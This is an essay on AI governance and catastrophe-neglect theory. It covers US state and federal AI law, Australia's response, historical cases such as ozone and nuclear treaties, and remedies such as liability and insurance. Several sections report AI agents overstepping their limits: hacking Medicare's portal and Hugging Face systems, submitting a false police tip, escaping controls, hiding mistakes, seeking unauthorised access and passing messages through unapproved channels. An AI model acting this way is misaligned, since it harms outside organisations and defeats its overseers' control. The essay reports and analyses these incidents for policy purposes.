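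All three laws leave most of the work to the companies. State officials receive documents, and they can seek fines afterwards, but they can't hold back a dangerous model. The agencies also have other core tasks. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Wilson's theory suggests that AI will get little attention in either place unless it has its own staff and budget.

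### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress could pass a law that overrides these laws, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

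Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument is strong when applied to the order itself, because a president can't override state law just by signing an order. Congress can override state law, however, and so can agencies where Congress has given them authority.

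The most serious proposal in Congress was bipartisan. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September the bill was competing with dozens of other AI bills, five of which Bullis (2026) highlighted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

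Supporters of pre-emption have a point about duplication. Writing three slightly different reports adds little safety, and a single national regulator could hire better experts than fifty state offices. A federal law with compulsory reporting and audits would be better than the present mixture of state laws and voluntary federal programmes. But if Congress cancelled the state laws and kept the federal programmes voluntary, nobody in the United States could require a frontier developer to report an incident.

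Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, which made a federal law without such requirements less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In November, after a senator asked for them, the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from them who knew what and when.

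OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

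OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for public tips about security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until a routine check almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

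| Period | Days | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, in its records, though its staff may not have noticed |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days. The first 54 may be more worrying, because a company that takes almost two months to find out what its own agent did can't report it within 72 hours of the incident. Under most reporting laws, the deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, so these laws don't address slow detection.

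OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the Australian government anything. Australia's main reporting rules apply to the victim of a breach. An organisation that loses personal information must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely, and operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyberattacks, in some cases within 12 hours. These rules are designed for break-ins by criminals, who would never report themselves, and not for a company that discovers that its own software was the intruder.

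Foreign law would not have helped much. The breach doesn't seem to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured. The EU's rules mostly concern models on the European market, and this was an internal agent. The White House's framework covers testing before release, but the agent did its damage while OpenAI was still using it internally.

Once the government knew of the breach, Services Australia treated the email as a report of an ordinary software flaw, which its cybersecurity team handles. The AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Blame avoidance predicts this worry, but any government would want to prepare an accurate statement first.

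Prime minister Anthony Albanese soon described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The article also reported that three other government systems might be affected. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

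### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident in the United States followed almost the same timetable. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

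That was 81 days after the tip, compared with 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were angry that they hadn't heard for months. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, which prevented the harm but also left the police no chance of discovering the problem themselves.

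Two cases are too few to show how long such delays usually are, and both became known only because the companies searched their own records and disclosed what they found. Less careful developers may have had incidents that nobody knows about. The similar delays suggest that slow detection is not limited to one company.

Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that the incidents prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, but other coverage doesn't mention a directive. No federal agency is responsible for collecting reports of such incidents and passing them on, so a police department still has to rely on the developer to tell it if an AI system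 has tampered with its website.

### Laws that came before a disaster

The theory is wrong to predict that governments will wait for a catastrophe. The EU and three American states passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before one had happened. The EU finished its AI Act in 2024, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, well before the incidents of summer 2026. Australia fits the theory better because the Medicare breach is speeding up its legislation, though the breach did far less damage than the disasters that usually lead to new laws.

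The laws are also easy to comply with, which helps explain why they passed. Publishing a safety framework takes a frontier developer little effort, and most already did so voluntarily. More demanding bills tended to fail, like California's SB 1047, or to lose their strictest clauses, like the RAISE Act. Legislatures have been willing to act early on AI, but mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they are doing.

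The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a counterexample, since it has a duty that covers catastrophic risks and the power to enforce it. But it had only a little over 125 staff in 2025, and they also handle research funding, standards and support for European AI companies. Its enforcement powers only began in August 2026, and a request to withdraw a leading American model would set off a trade dispute with Washington. If the Commission does request the withdrawal of a model it considers dangerous, it will have done what the theory says agencies avoid. Even then, it could do little about an agent like the one that broke into Medicare's portal, because OpenAI had not put that agent on the market.

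## How AI compares with catastrophes that societies acted on

The laws and agencies that deal with catastrophic AI risk are weak, but societies have sometimes acted in time against other large dangers. According to catastrophe-neglect theory, they succeeded where the usual causes of neglect were weak, for example because everyone could see the harm or because no one gained by free-riding. The theory therefore predicts that societies will neglect AI risk to the extent that those causes are strong. A binding international limit on AI adopted despite strong causes of neglect would be evidence against the theory.

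*Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to show how countries can rationally let a catastrophe happen even though all of them want to avoid it and have the means to do so. It also identifies when they would act together. Most of the paper is about climate change, but it applies the same reasoning to the Year 2000 computer problem, drug resistance and nuclear arms control.

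In a model by Barrett (2013), treaties can easily coordinate countries that know exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies, if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten countries 40, and they can prevent it by making 50 units of cuts in total, at a cost of 1 per unit. If the other nine have each made 5 units of cuts, the tenth can spend 5 to save itself 40, so it has no reason to free-ride. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. One more unit of cuts then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth only 0.4 to the country that pays 1 for it. So no country makes cuts, although each unit would be worth 4 to the ten countries together.

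In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with volunteers playing for money. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it and almost always failed when they didn't. Nobody knows how capable AI can become before it is catastrophically dangerous, so AI looks more like the game with an unknown threshold.

### Five dangers that societies dealt with

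In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, while urging Congress to wait two or three years for that research. Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975 without waiting for that research, and other companies followed, which left US producers with too many factories and flat prices for more than a decade. In the early 1980s new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

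In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing over whether CFCs had caused it, but the hole alarmed the public more than a declining trend had. DuPont explained in 1986 that it had favoured waiting because the theory predicted only gradual depletion. That June, two of its scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried, and in September the company endorsed international limits.

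DuPont also had a commercial reason to support limits on CFCs. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price and face less competition, but customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production, and Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, later committed the company to a total phase-out by the turn of the century.

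The treaty also let members restrict trade with countries that stayed out. *Earth stewardship* credits this threat with part of the treaty's success, because it gave countries a reason to join once others had. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the harm was easy to explain (a higher risk of skin cancer), that scientists agreed on the cause, and that some influential countries would have gained even by acting alone.

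International efforts to control nuclear weapons failed before any succeeded. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish cheats, with no right of veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its bomb in 1949.

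Later agreements were narrower. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up weapons and accepted inspections. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2025 nine had them.

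Smallpox killed about two million people a year in the mid-1960s, but the vaccine was cheap and survived hot climates, no animal carried the virus, and everyone who caught it developed a rash that health workers could recognise. The Soviet Union proposed the eradication campaign and donated more than a billion doses, the United States provided money and experts, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries also gained, because they could stop vaccinating their own people. Every 26 days, by a common estimate, the United States saves as much as it contributed to the campaign.

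The search for dangerous asteroids needed no treaty. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. Four years later NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It reached that goal around 2011, spending about $4 million in a typical year. Congress also gave NASA the much bigger job of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, partly because Congress had not paid for the telescopes it needed.

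The Year 2000 problem arose because many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of the worldwide repair bill start at about $300 billion. Each bank or airline would suffer most from its own failures, so it had little reason to free-ride, and nobody could move the deadline. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a hoax. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, although they may have depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

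### Seven conditions

These cases suggest seven conditions that make action easier. The table includes the Baruch Plan because it is the one clear failure.

| Condition | Ozone | Baruch Plan | Later nuclear treaties | Smallpox | Asteroid survey | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm or alarming event | Ozone hole | Hiroshima | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | Millions of deaths | Comet hits Jupiter | No, but a fixed date |
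| Agreed measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable substitute or remedy | New chemicals | No | Underground tests, civilian reactors | Vaccine | Telescopes | Corrected software |
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compliance that others can check | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Mostly not needed |
| Industry that gains | DuPont | No | Reactor makers | Little | Little | Software firms |
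| Reward for joining | Trade | No | Nuclear technology | End of vaccination | Not needed | Not needed |

The ozone treaty and the later nuclear treaties had all seven advantages. Others succeeded without all seven, sometimes because one advantage made up for the lack of another. Smallpox eradication needed every country's cooperation, but every country wanted it. The Baruch Plan failed even though the atomic bombings had vividly demonstrated the danger and only two countries really mattered. It lacked inspections that both sides would accept and a reward for the Soviet Union. This suggests that alarm isn't enough, though one failure is weak evidence.

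The bigger difficulty is selection bias. Successful campaigns leave treaties, budgets and archives for historians to study, while dangers that no government took up leave almost nothing. If an alarming event came before eight of ten successes and also before 72 of 90 ignored problems, the share would be 80 percent in both groups, and the events would appear to have made no difference. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that such events help. Historians can't make the full comparison because nobody has a list of the ignored problems.

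Drug resistance, one of Barrett's examples, shows why the missing cases matter. Resistant bacteria directly cause more than a million deaths a year, and laboratories can measure resistance well, but no binding treaty limits the use of antibiotics. The table also has more conditions than cases, so it can't show which conditions led societies to act. Scoring AI on these conditions can therefore identify obstacles, but it can't give the odds of success.

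### Scoring AI

| Condition | In AI's favour | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm or alarming event | AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026 | Nobody died, and most people noticed no effect | Partly met |
| Agreed measurement | METR and Anthropic made similar estimates of how much AI research had sped up | Companies measure their models in different units, and nobody knows the threshold for catastrophe | Not met |
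| Affordable substitute or remedy | Weaker or more specialised models can do many jobs | They can't do everything that customers buy the best models for | Mostly not met |
| Few actors | A handful of companies lead, nearly all in the United States and China | Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public | Disputed |
| Compliance that others can check | Large numbers of chips are hard to hide | Better algorithms are easy to hide | Disputed |
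| Industry that gains | OpenAI has asked for compulsory rules | No company has a more profitable replacement to sell | Disputed |
| Reward for joining | Countries could offer members access to chips | No such treaty exists | Not met |

The number of actors depends on the danger. Six companies signed the White House accord in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Adding the leading Chinese developers still makes a short list, probably shorter than the list of countries that smallpox campaigners had to persuade in Africa alone. But a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that can be copied. When Meta shared its first Llama model with researchers in February 2023, someone posted it online within about a week for anyone to download. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and nobody can recall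 them afterwards.

An agreement among a few frontier AI companies could address most of the danger if the main threat is losing control of the most capable models, but it would mostly just give society time to prepare defences if the main threat is a terrorist using a model that is a year or two old.

Supporters of AI treaties often compare chips with uranium. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, and a data centre that holds 100,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips, but chips can be diverted. In early December 2026, members of Congress asked Nvidia's chief executive whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known of any diversion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

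The other problem is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project two years from now could do with 10,000 chips what takes 80,000 today. An agreement that limits chips would have to keep lowering its limits. It could still be worth having, as the 1963 test ban was, but developers could keep advancing through better algorithms from the start, much as that treaty let countries keep testing nuclear weapons underground.

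Auditors who work inside a company can see its algorithms. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The first laws to require such checks are new. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

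It is harder to judge whether the industry would gain from a rule. In September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national standards, including independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules would make rivals bear the same costs and might make customers trust the product more. But DuPont switched from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them when CFCs had become a poor business and it could see a better one. Sales of AI are still growing very fast, and a limit on capability would restrict the industry's best product without creating a market for another.

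Maxwell and Briscoe's broader lesson is that companies in the same industry have different interests, so some may join coalitions of "the green and the greedy". For AI, the greedy might be firms that sell auditing, monitoring software or chips with built-in controls. They are small compared with the developers, though a rule requiring their products and services would make them bigger.

The reward for joining an agreement may be the easiest condition for governments to change. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips regardless of what it does about safety, so they give it no reason to cooperate. The US could offer access in return for inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear reactors. American officials who see the chips as a military advantage would resist this, much as the Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan.

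### The incidents of 2026

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how such events affect policy. In one of his cases, the 1989 spill from the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress over who should pay for oil spills.

Several incidents in 2026 could have done the same for AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI published in September, in which models hid mistakes, looked for access they had not been given, or passed messages between environments that should have been separate. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases,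 according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

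These were odd focusing events. They left nothing to photograph, and the public depended on the companies' own accounts of what had happened.

### What policy followed

Legislators reacted quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management began investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

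The incidents did not cause all of this activity. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a bill in September, and that people close to the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A frightened insider may have moved these senators more than the breach did, though Coxon's warning might have had less effect without the breach.

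Congress didn't pass any of these bills before the midterms. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) in mid-September that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. By the end of the month, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass in time concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". The measure's focus fits the evidence that voters respond most to AI's everyday costs.

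The White House moved faster but asked for less. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force then gave companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

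One of Barrett's experiments gives a reason for caution about such pledges. Players who made public promises and faced naming and shaming agreed on a higher goal and promised more. But most then gave less than they had promised, and barely more than players who made no such promises, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a fixed date, but not whether it acts on the auditor's findings.

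The bills that appeared in early December were much stronger. Hashim and colleagues describe three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that Trahan worked on in June.

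Five months without a law isn't slow by historical standards:

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout hits a Japanese fishing boat, March 1954 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Scientists report the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| Exxon Valdez spill, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 1 year 5 months |
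| Comet hits Jupiter, July 1994 | NASA's asteroid goal, 1998 | About 4 years |
| AI models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Voluntary accord, September 2026 | About 2 months |

It is therefore too early to call the 2026 incidents a failed focusing event. But the ozone layer didn't change much between 1985 and 1987, whereas AI models may change a great deal in two years.

### Whether near misses alarm or reassure

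Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and people often draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In a 2008 study by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who read that a spacecraft mission had escaped disaster only by luck rated its manager about as highly as people who read that it had succeeded without trouble. Both groups rated the manager well above those who read that the mission had failed. Later studies by the same researchers found that people who knew of past storms that had done no damage took fewer precautions against the next one. The effect reversed when the description stressed how close the disaster had come.

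Foam had hit NASA's space shuttles on many flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Hawley has accused OpenAI of something similar. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he wrote that the company knew by May that its agents were communicating through channels it had not approved, and that it restarted tests in early July without understanding what they were doing. If he is right, the people best placed to act on the early warnings took them as reassurance, as NASA's managers did.

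The public could see the incidents as a warning of worse to come or as the result of careless engineering. Some technologists, including Anthropic's chief executive, fear that the Hugging Face breach was only the beginning, while many security experts say that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and that its own controls had also fallen short. The experts' explanation sounds reassuring because it blames careless engineering rather than rogue machines, but it also means that leading companies skipped basic precautions with systems they regard as potentially catastrophic.

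The polls of September 2026 suggest alarm more than reassurance, though no pollster asked the same people before and after the breach. The clearest effect was on the developers. OpenAI paused some training, and Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slowdown. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants Congress to treat the incidents as failures of a whole system, with a view to regulation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports a call for a federal agency to investigate them, on the grounds that luck has limited the harm so far and cannot replace the law.

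Aviation has made near misses useful in a similar way. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots can report close calls, usually without punishment, and analysts use the reports to warn others. OpenAI's new process resembles the reporting part of this system. Any employee can flag a case, and the company says it will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve outsiders will generally take longer, although the Medicare breach showed that those are the cases others most need to know about.

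## What the theory implies for safety policy

Aviation's reporting system deals with one cause of neglect, not knowing how often things nearly go wrong. It would do little about a well-known danger that nobody had reason to prevent. A remedy works only if it fits the cause of the neglect, so catastrophe-neglect theory doesn't recommend any single policy.

If people haven't noticed a danger, the remedy is to tell them. The polls show that this has mostly happened in the United States, but people outside the AI companies still lack more specific facts, such as how often AI agents escape their developers' controls.

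If people have noticed the danger but rank other problems higher, campaigners can link it to harms that voters already feel. Another approach is to make prevention depend less on public attention. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades*, proposed insulating civil servants from mass demands for regulation and giving the public an easily accessible database of scientific findings about risk. Their concern was overreaction, but insulation could also protect a programme after the public loses interest. The drawback is that lobbyists have the most influence when few voters are watching.

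If the incentives are wrong, knowledge and attention aren't enough. The owners in the limited-liability example turn down a worthwhile safety measure even though they know the risk exactly.

| Cause of neglect | What a remedy must do | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| People lack the facts | Produce and publish them | Incident reports, independent tests |
| Other problems come first | Keep prevention going when attention falls | Rules agreed in advance, standing bodies with long budgets, draft laws |
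| Companies gain by taking the risk | Make them bear more of the harm, or pay for safety | Strict liability, compulsory insurance, subsidies |
| Rivals would overtake anyone who stopped | Bind all of them and let each check the others | Verified agreements |

### Rules that take effect at a threshold

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a rule that requires stronger safeguards for a model only once it reaches a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to give people expert help with weapons of mass destruction. People can agree on this rule even if they disagree about whether the danger will ever arrive.

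Stock exchanges have used a rule like this since 1988. After the crash of October 1987, US regulators approved "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The rule stayed in force through long periods when few people outside finance thought about it, and it halted trading four times in March 2020. But it misfired once, in October 1997. The original trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 percent. Regulators had since raised the trigger, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of 7 percent closed the market early. Regulators switched to percentages the next year.

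AI laws face the same problem. LawAI told California's expert group on frontier models that a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for unless it is regularly updated. California's computing threshold already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy was the best-known test of if-then rules for AI. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote it, the company credited the old version with some successes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and the policy had pushed Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so the idea survived even though Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

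The thresholds worked badly. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. No measure of dangerous abilities is as immediate and undisputed as a stock price, so a company under commercial pressure can always find room for doubt.

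Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to build in a way to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Possible triggers include 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, or an AI concealing its abilities, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

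But the bill's definitions seem to exclude the incident that prompted it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of them was unreleased.

### Budgets that outlast attention

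Governments usually fund prevention one year at a time, so the money can disappear when interest fades. The US national stockpile handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and officials had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

Congress did better with Project BioShield in 2004. It set aside $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Drug companies could invest in products with no ordinary customers because they knew the government would have the money to buy them. The fund outlasted the fear that followed the anthrax letters of 2001, although Congress moved some of the money to other purposes. When the ten years ended, Congress went back to yearly budgets.

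Fees are another way to protect a budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would bring in about $68 million a year from that company alone, more than four times the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An agency could come to depend on the companies that pay for it, so legislators would have to set the fee by formula and keep it out of any negotiation over a particular model.

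Funding also can't make up for the lack of a legal standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Without such a requirement, even an agency with a ten-year budget could only advise developers on their safety practices.

### Making developers pay for harm

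Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to prove that a company was careless. That is hard when the company holds the evidence. Strict liability removes this requirement, and courts already apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. Companies that publish a model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

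Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win in court, but a company still can't pay more than it owns. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would therefore make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes $50 trillion of harm, and its rivals are together worth $9.5 trillion. The company could cover 1 percent of the damage alone, and the whole industry could cover 20 percent. The careless company's owners would still lose at most $500 billion, so the extra pressure to be careful would come from its rivals, which would have $9.5 trillion at stake. To apply that pressure, the companies would need to inspect each other's work, which is awkward when they guard their methods and may already face antitrust lawsuits for talking to each other.

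Compulsory insurance would make the insurer an inspector that isn't a competitor. It would also create moral hazard, because an insured company has less to lose. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh this effect. He recommends requiring insurance for catastrophes but not for routine claims. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, and they might own it jointly. He would bar a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers only that company.

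Nuclear utilities did something similar after Three Mile Island, setting up a mutual insurer that still covers American reactors. Insurance holds up fairly well after public attention fades because premiums come due every year. Car insurers founded a safety institute in 1959, and its crash tests still influence how manufacturers design cars. Cyber insurance is a worse precedent. CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but not reduce it much.

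Investors could take on some of the losses that insurers refuse to cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer would have to pay more interest if investors considered it careless. But liability, insurance and bonds all depend on someone surviving to collect the money, so they can't replace rules that apply before a company builds or uses a model.

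### Paying for defence

Safety methods that rivals can copy earn their inventor little, so governments or donors have to pay for many of them. Funders can struggle to know what to buy. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines, payable only for vaccines that met a published standard. The promise was legally binding, so it didn't depend on continued interest. More than 150 million children had received the vaccines by 2020.

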